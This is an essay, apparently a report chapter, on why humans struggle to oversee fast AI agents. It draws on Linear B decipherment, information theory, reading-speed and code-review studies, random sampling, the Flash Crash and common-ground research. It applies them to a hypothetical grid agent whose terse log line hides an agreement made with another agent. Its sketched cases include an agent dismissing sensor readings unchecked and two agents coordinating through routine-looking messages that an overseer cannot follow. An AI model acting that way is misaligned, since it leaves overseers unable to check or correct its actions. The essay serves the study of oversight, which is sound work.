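He also suspected that some of Kober's related words were place names and the adjectives formed from them, a pattern that PRI (2013) illustrates with "Brooklyn" and "Brooklynite". Amnisos was the harbour of Knossos, and a syllabary would spell it roughly *a-mi-ni-so*. Only one suitable word on the tablets, 08-73-30-12, had signs 08 and 30 in the right places. Its second sign was in column I, where *mi* belonged. Reading the word as Amnisos made sign 12 *so*, which meant that the vowel in column II was *o* and sign 52 was *no*. Another common name, 70-52-12, now read *?o-no-so*, which was surely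 Knossos.

The adjectives became *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*, which match Greek forms if the scribes left out certain final sounds. The words for "boy" and "girl" became *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, close to the early Greek that philologists had reconstructed. Ventris had expected a relative of Etruscan, and he called the note in which he tried Greek "a frivolous digression". This makes the result more credible, since he had not set out to find Greek.

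Other evidence soon supported the solution. Chadwick, who did not yet know Ventris, applied the sound values to the tablets himself and within four days had found 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris had not noticed. In 1953, the same values gave *ti-ri-po-de*, Greek for "two tripods", on a newly discovered tablet that nobody could have used to work them out. The word was followed by a picture of a three-legged vessel and the numeral 2.

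Earlier attempts had failed because they lacked this discipline. Vladimir Georgiev believed the language was archaic Greek mixed with an older one. He could therefore read any word he liked as Greek and attribute the rest to the older language. He translated one phrase as "to the great grandmother-eagle". Chadwick gives the present reading as "in the month of Karaerios", and the two versions assign a different value to every sign. Georgiev later accepted Ventris's solution.

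Even a correct translation can leave a reader puzzled. One tablet from Pylos records 14 women who were slaves of the priestess "on account of sacred gold". Chadwick asks which priestess this was, what the sacred gold was and what transaction the scribe meant to record. The scribe wrote for people who already knew these details, as the agent did when it wrote "as agreed".

### Scripts that remain unread

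Linear B's scribes took many of their signs from Linear A, an older Cretan script. Scholars can therefore guess at the pronunciation of much of Linear A, but they don't know what the words mean. Mint's *Cracking the code* argues that every successful decipherment has had an anchor, such as a bilingual text or a known related language, and that Linear A has neither. A version of the article in Stuff puts the surviving Linear A text at about 7,500 characters. According to Observatory's *Cracking Linear A*, most of the texts are inventories, which contain nouns and numerals but hardly any verbs or sentences. Knowing that a text is an inventory helps a reader begin, but inventories reveal little about a language's grammar.

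Rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, presents nearly the opposite problem. It survives carved into about two dozen wooden tablets and other objects, with some 15,000 legible glyphs in total. The language was probably an earlier form of Rapa Nui, which people on the island still speak, although Tahitian has changed it a great deal. But slave raids and epidemics in the 1860s killed most of the people who might have known how to read the tablets. In 1886, William Thomson, a US Navy paymaster, asked an old man named Ure Va'e Iko to read from photographs of them. He recited fluently, but when Thomson's party swapped one photograph for another, he carried on with the same story. Scholars agree that part of one tablet contains a lunar calendar, but they don't agree on how to read the rest, or even on whether the glyphs record full sentences.

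| Script | Sounds | Language | Amount of text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear B | Unknown at first | Greek, which nobody expected | Thousands of inscriptions | Read since 1952 |
| Etruscan | Known, from the Greek alphabet | No close relative that scholars can read | A large collection, mostly short | Readable aloud, partly understood |
| Linear A | Partly guessed from Linear B | No confirmed relative | About 7,500 characters | Not understood |
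| Rongorongo | Unknown | Probably early Rapa Nui | About 15,000 glyphs | Not understood, except for a calendar |

Etruscan shows that more text doesn't make up for every other shortage, but a small amount can be enough if the language is known. National Geographic's *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world* reports that work on Linear Elamite, a script from ancient Iran, stalled for decades because scholars had only about 40 inscriptions. But they already knew Elamite from cuneiform texts. The archaeologist François Desset found the names of known kings in inscriptions on silver vessels, and he and his colleagues published a proposed decipherment in 2022. Some specialists still dispute parts of it.

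The linguist Elizabeth Barber has tried to work out how much text a decipherer needs. In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), she distinguishes finding a solution from proving one. Below a certain amount of text, which depends on the type of script and language, nobody can prove or disprove a proposed decipherment. She thinks the surviving Linear A texts fall short of that amount if the language is unrelated to any we know, and barely reach it otherwise. The Phaistos Disc, a single Cretan object with 241 stamped signs, falls far short, so its many proposed translations can't be tested.

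Her point applies to a claim made in June 2026 by Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, who announced that he had deciphered Linear A as an extinct Semitic language. He guessed that a word in a prayer formula came from a Semitic root meaning "to dwell", and used programs written by an AI system to test the pattern on other texts. Mint reported that he had assigned values to 40 signs and compiled a lexicon of 408 words. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), by an acquaintance of his, said that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work. Three years earlier, Barber had singled out Semitic as a type of language that the existing texts would not be enough to decipher. Semitic languages divide meaning between consonants and vowels, whereas each sign in Linear A combines a consonant and a vowel. With so few surviving characters, a 408-word lexicon could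 look consistent and still be wrong. A stronger test would be a new tablet with a picture of something that the lexicon already names.

### How much text is enough

For codes, there is an exact way to ask how much text a reader needs. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, derived it in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). His unicity distance is the length of coded text at which, on average, only one solution still makes sense:

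U = H(K) ÷ D

H(K) is the codebreaker's uncertainty about the key, measured in bits. D is the redundancy of the hidden language, the difference between the information a letter could carry and what it does carry in ordinary text.

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout. There are 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on), and log₂(26!) is about 88 bits. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries about 4.7 bits. English letters are much easier to predict, and on a common estimate each carries about 1.5 bits, which leaves a redundancy of 3.2 bits a letter. The unicity distance is then 88 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters.

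This is because wrong keys rarely produce English. With a redundancy of 3.2 bits a letter, a wrong key has about a 1 in 2^(3.2N) chance of turning a coded text of N letters into something that passes for English. There are about 2^88 keys to try, so the expected number of wrong keys that yield sensible text is 2^(88 − 3.2N). This number is 2^56 for a ten-letter message, about one at 28 letters, and less than one hundred-billionth at 40 letters. The formula shows whether the text contains enough evidence to identify the right key, but not how to find it or how long the search will take.

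This calculation assumes that the codebreaker knows the hidden language. She rejects a wrong key because its output is not English, and the 3.2 bits come from measurements of English. If she didn't know the language, *wug talib no* might be good text, and she would have no reason to reject the key that produced it. The language may be as redundant as English, but she can't use that redundancy until she has learned some of the vocabulary and grammar.

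Knowing the language makes a very large difference. The key to a syllabary of 87 signs contains about 440 bits of information. If a decipherer knew the language exactly and each sign carried just two bits of redundancy, 220 signs of text would be enough in theory, a small fraction of what survives of Linear A. In practice, even a related language differs from the one being deciphered, the spelling rules are uncertain, and names are hard to predict. Ventris had to work out the grammar from the pattern of word endings before he had any language to compare it with.

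### Translation by plausibility

A newer theory relies on knowing what speakers might plausibly say, rather than on knowing their language. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask whether a computer could learn to translate without examples of correct translations. They were all working with Project CETI, which aims to understand sperm whales. They count a translation as good if it is close to what an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both English and whale, would give.

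The method considers many possible translators and picks the one whose output is most plausible overall. A language model might supply the plausibility scores, since it assigns a much higher probability to a calf nursing from its mother than to one nursing from its father. The theory assumes that the right translator is among the candidates, that the plausibility scores never rule out a correct translation and, in the main analysis, that different source texts have different translations. It covers only whether the data contain enough information, not how much computing time is needed to find the answer.

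Goldwasser and colleagues prove error bounds for two simplified models of language. In the first, each sentence reports a relation between two things, such as which animal eats which. Suppose a reader who knows that sharks eat both salmon and other sharks sees three Welsh sentences. *Siarc* occurs twice in one of them, so it probably means "shark". *Eog* occurs with it in another and may mean "salmon". The reader gets this far because the pattern of relations is similar in both languages. In simplified form, the bound on the share of mistranslated sentences is proportional to

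log n ÷ (α²d) + (1 ÷ α) × √(r log n ÷ m)

Here n is the number of things the target language can name, r is the number the source language can name, d is the average number of relations per thing, α is the agreement between the two bodies of knowledge, and m is the number of sentences collected. Halving α quadruples the first term. Collecting more sentences reduces only the second term. If two animals have the same relations to everything else, no amount of text will show which word names which animal. Richer relations reduce these ambiguities, so a more complex language can be easier to translate.

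The second model assumes nothing about grammar, only that some texts are nonsense in both languages, for instance because the laws of nature rule them out. Wrong translators eventually produce such nonsense, much as wrong keys produce gibberish. The bound on the error is proportional to the number of bits needed to specify a translator, and inversely proportional to both the number of texts and the share of texts that are nonsense in both languages. Ignoring constant factors, if translators take 1,000 bits to specify and a tenth of texts are nonsense, it would take about 100,000 texts to bring the error bound down to 10%.

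The researchers checked these results on small artificial languages and call the theory a first step. It doesn't establish that whales say anything that can be translated into English. The researchers also describe a case in which two beings talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural, even though the fluent output is misleading. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) applies the approach to codes that artificial agents develop among themselves. These codes are useful for testing it because experimenters can see what the agents were looking at.

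Research on whale communication is still mostly about the form of the signals. Sperm whales exchange codas, which are short bursts of clicks. In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024) analysed 8,719 codas from whales near Dominica. They found 18 rhythms and five tempos, as well as extra clicks that whales sometimes added and small changes in timing that they copied from one another. Beguš and colleagues (2025) reported differences in sound quality within codas that resemble those between human vowels. Biologists have evidence that some codas mark which clan a whale belongs to. But these studies describe the signals without translating them, so they are closer to Kober's work on Linear B than to Ventris's decipherment.

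The philosopher Constantine Sandis doubts that such a dictionary could capture what animals mean. In *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, he argues that sharing a concept requires sharing a form of life and its everyday practices, so animals may have concepts that we lack. He accepts that dogs have some grasp of "wait" or "walking home" and can learn to press buttons that play recordings of such words. He thinks this works because owners and dogs already share the activities the words describe, and the button merely replaces the dog's earlier way of asking.

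Goldwasser and colleagues partly concede the point, since they expect their mermaid to translate some exchanges only as "something about echolocation". How serious this problem is depends on how much whales and people share. Both nurse their young, avoid danger and keep track of relatives, so messages about these things seem translatable even on Sandis's view. He could still object that a text-only method misses this common ground, because the shared practices appear in what whales do together and not in recordings of their clicks. That is a good reason to record their behaviour too, and to play codas back to them to see whether they react as a proposed translation predicts.

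### Advantages an overseer has

An overseer of an AI system has several advantages over Ventris. She knows the language and subject of most of what the agent writes, and the meter at Ashby gives her an outside check. She can also have the agent repeat its work under changed conditions, which no decipherer can do with a Minoan scribe. If the grid operator has saved the sensor data and the contents of the agent's context window, and the developer has kept the model, they can rerun the night with a faster ripple, or with the same ripple far from any wind farm, and see when the agent stops writing "type-6". This is the "Gavagai?" test, and they can repeat it with as many variations as they like.

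They can also generate as many samples as their compute allows, whereas a student of Linear A has to wait for an archaeologist to find another tablet. But the bound for the first model of translation implies that more samples of the same kind may not be enough. A million more reports from ordinary nights might never be enough to tell "slow" from "near a wind farm". The experiments have to include cases where the agent would write different things depending on which meaning is correct.

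Finally, researchers can examine and alter the agent's activations while it produces a report. Quine's translator could observe only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings, and Ventris had only inscribed clay tablets. If changing one internal pattern makes the agent stop using "type-6", that is evidence about what the term depends on, although researchers still have to find out what the pattern represents. Quine would not expect this to single out one correct translation, because he thought several would remain possible even given "the whole truth about nature". It could still rule out guesses that are consistent with the reports alone.

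The engineer probably can't run these tests herself, because they require the developer's equipment and the original records. Each test also covers only one version of the model. Chadwick observes that a code is completely secure only if it keeps changing or is so complicated that nobody can collect enough material to break it. A developer who updates the model every few months may change what "type-6" refers to without intending to hide anything. The engineer would then need new tests before relying on the old definition.

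## When a system writes faster than people can read

The tests that could settle what "type-6" means would add to the engineer's reading, and she already has more text than she has time for. Because she reads slowly, an event may also be over before she has read the first line about it. When many agents act at once, ordering becomes a problem too, because there may be no single account that captures what happened. Hiring more readers would give each of them less to read, but none of them would read fast enough to keep up with the event.

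### How long a million tokens takes

Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. At three quarters of a word per token, a million tokens is 750,000 words:

750,000 ÷ 238 ≈ 3,150 minutes ≈ 52 hours

That is more than a working week to read the text once, without breaks. Someone who reads 300 words a minute would need about 42 hours, and someone who reads 175 would need about 71. The four million tokens from the engineer's night would take her about 210 hours. In the half hour before her next shift, she can read about 7,100 words, roughly a quarter of one percent of the total.

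Speed reading would not let people keep up. The eyes take in text only while they are still. Brysbaert quotes a rough estimate that they pause about four times a second and see seven or eight letters clearly each time, which works out at about 280 words a minute. A review he cites found that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even at that speed, a million tokens would take more than 12 hours to read.

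The average reading speed is probably too high for an overseer, who reads to find what is wrong. In one of several older tests closer to her task, students read paragraphs of about 52 words and marked a word near the end that did not fit. Students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At these speeds, a million tokens would take between 81 and 96 hours to read. Students read about 309 words a minute on a similar test with text for primary school children, so reading speed depends heavily on the difficulty of the text, and an agent's reasoning about voltage timing is not easy to read.

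Delivering the words faster might not help much either. Brysbaert found that people read about as fast as the fastest speech they can follow, which suggests that the limit is how quickly they understand language. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes Zheng and Meister's survey of tasks involving typing, movement, perception and memory. In all of them, people processed around 10 bits of information a second, counting only the distinctions that changed the outcome of the task. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant with a huge number of channels might eventually match the rate of a phone call.

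Other estimates differ because they count different things. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites research that puts human speech at about 39 bits a second when measured in sounds and about 13 when measured in words. These figures make it unlikely that a better screen would let people read ten times faster, but they are a poor guide to how much an overseer can check. The engineer supplies only one bit when she approves or rejects a command, however long she needed to think first.

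A person of average reading speed reads about five tokens a second. If an agent writes 50 tokens a second, nine or ten people would have to read without a break to keep up with it, and a thousand such agents would require about 9,500 readers. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote a description of the steps of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created the programming agent Claude Code. At the fourth step, "hundreds to thousands of agents run" and people look only at exceptions. Cherny placed Anthropic at the third step and moving towards the fourth. Bodkin and colleagues warn that the volume of output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems write anything that experts could not understand.

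The obvious remedy is to read a short explanation instead. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on what such an explanation can cover. They consider a complete explanation, from which someone could calculate how likely the system is to give any output in response to any input. Leaving out small terms, they show that on average

length of explanation + system's surprise at the right output ≥ complexity of the right output

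Surprise is low for a system that performs well. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. A complete explanation of a good system could serve as part of such a program, so if the right outputs are very complex, the explanation can't be short.

This leaves room for useful summaries. A complete explanation would cover everything the agent might do on any night, but the engineer only wants to know what it did at 03:12. Suzuki and Wang also say an explanation must be short to be interpretable, although people find encyclopaedias useful without reading them from beginning to end. They advise explaining only the parts that matter for the application, but someone still has to choose those parts, usually without having read the rest.

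### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies already have this problem. Programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, and a colleague traditionally reviews each one before it is merged into the product. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affected reviewers at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output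 after starting with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of anything that affected the whole company at once. It can't fully remove the effect of developers' choices about when to start and how much to use the tools.

The average developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46% to AI use, though they are more confident in the direction than the size. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

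| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the pattern looks like reviewers rationing their attention.

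The share of pull requests that merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author did more work than usual, but bug fixes did not make up a disproportionate share of it. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

These rates can't show whether anyone understood the code. A merge shows that a person or a program approved the change, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and traces it to a change, which is harder when fewer people have read the code. A low revert rate could therefore mean that the code is sound or that nobody has found its faults yet. He and his colleagues add that the measures miss incidents and code that is difficult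 to maintain. A direct test of comprehension would have been to ask reviewers to predict what a merged change would do with an unusual input.

Automated reviewers may help people keep up less than hoped. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review helped with quality and speed, but using it was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. Teams with the worst backlogs may have been the most likely to adopt it, so the survey doesn't show that AI review is useless.

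Bodkin and colleagues propose checking people's understanding directly. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research work, which might consist of hundreds of agent runs, and question the people responsible for it. Those people would have to explain its design, its behaviour and how they produced it, without help from an AI system. If they couldn't, its development would stop until they could. The auditors would not expect anyone to explain the internal causes of a model's behaviour.

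### What a random sample can rule out

Such audits are practical because the auditors examine only some of the work. The engineer could do the same with her agent's records. Suppose the three million words from one night are split into 100,000 messages of about 30 words each. She reads 300 random messages in about 38 minutes, looking for any in which the agent dismisses a sensor reading without checking it, and finds none.

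If a proportion *p* of all the messages contain this behaviour, the chance that none of the 300 do is about (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1%, this chance is about 5%:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If the agent had dismissed a reading in more than 1% of its messages, a sample of 300 would include at least one instance more than 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound, which is roughly three divided by the number of messages read. But 1% of the night's 100,000 messages is 1,000, so the agent could have dismissed a reading about 1,000 times without any instance appearing in the sample.

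| Messages read, with no instance found | Reading time | Instances that could remain among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 38 minutes | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 6 hours | About 100 |
| 30,000 | 63 hours | About 8 |

Sampling works well for estimating how often something common happens, but it is likely to miss something rare. If a single message contains the decision that leads to a blackout, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. She would have to read 95,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs also assumes that she recognises it whenever she sees it. If she overlooks half the instances, the bound doubles to about 2%.

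The 1% bound holds even for clustered events if she draws each message independently from the whole night. But isolated messages are hard to understand, so she may prefer to read ten complete episodes of 30 messages each. If the behaviour fills some episodes and is absent from others, she has effectively made only ten observations, and up to 26% of episodes could contain it. An overall rate also doesn't show how concentrated the events are, which can affect the harm they do. A thousand dismissed readings spread across the grid might do no harm, while a thousand in ten minutes at one substation could cause a blackout.

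A sample also covers only the conditions in which she drew it, so messages from calm nights may show nothing about how the agent behaves in a storm. Some behaviour isn't visible in any one message. For example, two agents could reach a dangerous arrangement through twenty messages that each look routine.

She can improve her chances by reading some messages before others. An ordinary program can find each switching command in the action log and pull out the message that came just before it. If there are 200 of these messages, she can read them all in about 25 minutes and then read a random sample of the rest. Reading the selected messages protects her against dangers she can describe in advance, and the sample gives her at least a small chance of finding the others.

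### The Flash Crash of 2010

Even a good sample would have come too late on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. At 2:32 pm, the investment firm Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program that carried out the sale aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). It would therefore sell faster if other traders bought and sold more.

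FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-Mini fell 5% in about four and a half minutes. In that time, an average person could read about 1,070 words. At 2:45:28, an exchange safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices then stabilised.

Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and released preliminary findings twelve days after it (SEC, 2010). Their final report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), is dated 30 September, almost five months after the few minutes of trading it examines.

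CME Group (2010), which ran the exchange where the E-Mini traded, objected to the weight the report gave to the large sale. It said the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the price reached its lowest point, and sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its second point agrees with FOW's figure of about 35,000 contracts sold by 2:45. A seller with a small share of the trades could still have set off the fall.

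*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists several other explanations. The data firm Nanex pointed to a surge of quotes and delays in the system that distributed them, combined with bad news from Greece and the E-Mini sale. Other researchers blamed a self-reinforcing process in which prices became less informative and fewer people were willing to trade. Almost five years after the crash, CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, and alleged that he had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing in a criminal case, and CFTC announced a proposed settlement in which he admitted its allegations. Neither the plea nor the settlement settled how much his orders contributed to the crash.

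Investigators can know that one trade came before another without knowing whether the first caused the second. With many AI agents, they might not even know which action came first. Suppose two agents on the grid each keep an accurate list of ten actions, but their clocks disagree by an unknown amount. There are 184,756 ways to merge the two lists while keeping each agent's actions in sequence. A message between the agents would rule out many of these, because one agent must have sent it before the other read it.

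Accurate clocks wouldn't remove the problem entirely. An agent that switched a line at 03:12:05 may have read its sensors before another agent moved load at 03:12:04, in which case the later action was not a response to the earlier one. Even if the two actions were independent, a written summary has to mention one of them first, and the engineer may take that one for the cause.

### Slowing the system down

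CME Group says the five-second pause led to the recovery by giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing supports this but doesn't prove it. An average person can read about 20 words in five seconds, so nobody could have used the pause to work out what was going on. If the pause helped, it did so by interrupting trading under a rule the exchange had written in advance. An overseer can set up a similar safeguard for behaviour she doesn't yet understand, as long as she can measure a warning sign.

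Pausing the agent long enough for people to read its output is much more disruptive. If the grid agent could write only as fast as the engineer reads, it would take almost nine days to produce one night's output, and an overloaded line must be relieved much sooner. Stopping the agent abruptly when it is halfway through moving load from one line to another might also leave the grid in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun. The operator would need a safe state to return to, and people or simpler software that could run the grid from there.

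Delays also give an organisation a reason to bypass its reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of changes with a written human review took about 114 hours or more to go from first draft to merge when delays were at their worst. The company later reduced its overall delays, mostly by sending fewer changes through written human review. The changes that still received one remained slower than before the surge.

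A more practical arrangement is to let the agent do routine work at full speed but require the engineer's approval for commands that are hard to undo. Whether this gives her real control depends on how many requests she gets. If she needs ten minutes to understand each one, she can handle 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the agent sends 480, she has one minute for each, enough to read about 240 words. A request may be only 30 words, but she may also need to read the much longer text it depends on.

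## When a report depends on text the overseer has not read

Even a short request can mislead the engineer if it depends on text she has never seen. Psychologists have similarly found that when two people keep talking about the same things, they soon develop a shorthand, and a third person who hears every word understands less than they do.

### How shared history shortens speech

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and take each other to share. Its introductory example is Alan telling Barbara about "my dogs", by which he may mean his feet. A remark becomes part of common ground only when both people believe the listener has understood it well enough for their present purpose. This requires more care with a telephone number than with gossip. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers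 repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

On this account, a contribution to a conversation has two parts. The speaker says something, and the listener then shows that she has understood it, perhaps with a nod, a suitable answer or a question. A listener can hear every word correctly without knowing what the speaker meant, just as the engineer read "as agreed" without knowing what had been agreed. In conversation she could ask "Agreed what?" and get an explanation before either party went on. But the agent wrote its line hours before she read it, so the exchange included no check that she would understand it.

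People in conversation also try to keep their combined effort low. They use a short expression if they expect it to be understood, and explain it only if it isn't. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, measured how this affects speech as two people build up a shared history. Eight pairs of students sat on either side of a screen, each student with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the matcher's cards in the same order as the director's. They could talk as much as they liked, and did the task six times with the cards in a new order each time.

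One director began by describing a figure as a person ice skating, "except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round it was "the ice skater". The averages followed the same pattern:

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | About 1 |
| Figures placed after one description and a simple "okay" | 18% | 84% |

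The falling number of cards in each round was probably not the only reason the directors needed fewer words. Descriptions shortened by 4.6 words from one card to the next in the first round but by only 0.4 in the sixth, although the number of remaining cards fell in the same way. By the sixth round, the pairs were relying on names they had already accepted. Someone with a perfect transcript of only that round would lack the earlier conversation that gave the names their meaning.

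Human speakers make some allowance for this. Studies by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) and others found that people return to longer descriptions when they get a new partner. But an AI agent predicts its next words from a context full of its earlier exchanges, so it may write to the engineer in the terms it used with the dispatch agent. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists several habits of AI systems that earlier research found harmful to mutual understanding, such as leaving most of the work of reaching that understanding to the person and signalling agreement without giving real evidence of understanding.

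### Hearing every word

Michael Schober and Herbert Clark added a third person to the card task in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989). This overhearer listened to everything the director and matcher said and tried to arrange the same 12 figures, but could not speak to them. Overhearers placed the figures less accurately than matchers did, even though both had heard the same words. A likely explanation is that the director kept talking until the matcher was satisfied, then moved on whether or not the overhearer had followed. Overhearers who joined in the third round did worse than those who had listened from the start.

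Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, ran a version with written transcripts, which are more like an agent's log. In one experiment, 60 people read isolated transcripts from other people's games and chose which of 12 pictures the writer meant. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing, so outsiders could often understand the shorthand. Readers did best with descriptions similar to ones other groups had used, presumably because anyone can see some likeness to an ice skater once they know to look for one.

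The researchers then picked ten games in which players had settled on unusual names. Of 196 new readers, about half read a whole game in order and the rest read it shuffled. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 2.2, and having played in the original game multiplied them by a further 4.4. For example, if someone reading the shuffled game were right 60% of the time, someone reading in order would be right about 77% of the time and a player about 94%. The players may also have tried harder than the paid readers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the players' advantage came from taking part.

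### How far the engineer is an overhearer

The engineer took no part in the midnight exchange, and the two agents ended it when each had what it needed to continue. If she starts reading at 03:12, she is like the overhearers who joined in the third round. She is worse off than any of the overhearers in one respect, because they knew that each description referred to one of 12 pictures in front of them, while she has no list of what "type-6" could mean. Unlike "the ice skater", the name also doesn't resemble what it refers to.

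But she can do things that Schober and Clark's overhearers could not. Written messages, unlike speech, stay available for review, and Clark and Brennan note that even a third party can go back over them. She can search the log for every earlier use of "type-6", reread the midnight exchange and compare it with the switching commands. She can also question the agent, whose answer is more useful if the exchange is still in its context window. Otherwise, the agent may produce a plausible explanation from whatever remains, which she would have to check against the log.

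She may even be able to recover more of the relevant background than anyone could for a human conversation. Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* distinguishes co-text, the text surrounding a word, from full context, which includes the situation and the world that people live in. The surrounding words won't always show, for example, whether "This is a very insightful paper" is praise or sarcasm. On Durt's account, a language model works only with co-text. If so, the operator can save everything in the agent's window at 03:12, whereas nobody can save everything that was on a colleague's mind. The saved text would still leave out what the model had learned in training, as well as facts about the grid that never reached the agent as text, some of which the engineer may know.

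### Four chunks and a million tokens

Even with the saved window, she may not be able to take it all into account. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) estimates that people can hold about four chunks in mind at once if they can't rehearse or regroup them. A chunk is anything familiar enough to count as one item, so the five letters of "Ashby" are a single chunk for the engineer. Several developers now offer models with context windows of a million tokens.

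Dividing one number by the other would be misleading, because a chunk can stand for a great deal of knowledge, and people use notes and long-term memory to get around the limit. The limit matters most when a decision depends on several passages together. Suppose the agent moved load at 03:12 because of the midnight agreement, a weather warning, a failed sensor, a repair note, a limit on the western line and a later correction to that limit. The engineer couldn't hold all six in mind, but she could follow the reasoning with them side by side on a screen.

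Finding the six is harder. A million tokens make 10,000 passages of 100 tokens each, which form nearly 50 million pairs, too many for her to check each one for a connection.

The agent has all 10,000 passages in its window, but models' recall falls as the window fills. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question about it that shared almost none of its words. For example, the sentence might state that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 99.3% with short texts but 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens. Newer models handle much longer texts. In February 2026, Anthropic published results from a test in which a model has to reproduce its reply to one of eight almost identical requests in a long conversation. With up to a million tokens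 of text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months earlier, scored 18.5%.

Both tests check whether a model can find something when asked. An agent at work has to notice, without being asked, that an old message is relevant to what it is doing. So the engineer can't assume that the agent took the correction to the western line's limit into account just because the correction was in its context window.

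### Labels, references and compaction

One reason an engineer may misread an agent's log is that the agent coins labels as it works. It may define "type-6" 600,000 tokens before the line the engineer reads, or never define it. Searching for the first use is quick and often helps, but the engineer can still miss a later message that widened the term to include slower ripples. In the card task, "the ice skater" kept its meaning because any change would have made the matcher place the wrong card, but the engineer has no comparable sign that the meaning of "type-6" has changed.

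A report can also depend on unread text when it refers to files and tool results. "Within the limits in the ratings file" is clear only to a reader who has the right version of the file. If someone edited it at 05:00, the engineer will open a version that the agent never saw. The software may also have shortened a long result before adding it to the context window, so the complete file would show her more than the agent saw. If the log stores only the agent's commands, she has to guess what they returned. To avoid these problems, the software needs to store each result exactly as it entered the window.

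The four-million-token history of a long task does not fit in a million-token window, so many agents use compaction. When the window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise its history and replaces the history with the summary. If 900,000 tokens become a summary of 3,000, each token of the summary replaces 300. The next compaction summarises that summary along with everything that followed it. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each round would have about a 73% chance of surviving three.

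Compaction keeps the agent from stopping in the middle of the night, and a good summary may help it find what matters. But afterwards the agent can take into account only a shorter version of what happened. An overseer may need both that version and the full history to understand a single line of the agent's report.

### One line with three readings

The line from 03:12 reads, "Type-6 ripple at Ashby again. Handled as agreed with the dispatch agent. No further action." On its own, this sounds like a closed incident, so the engineer might let the load return to Ashby for the morning peak.

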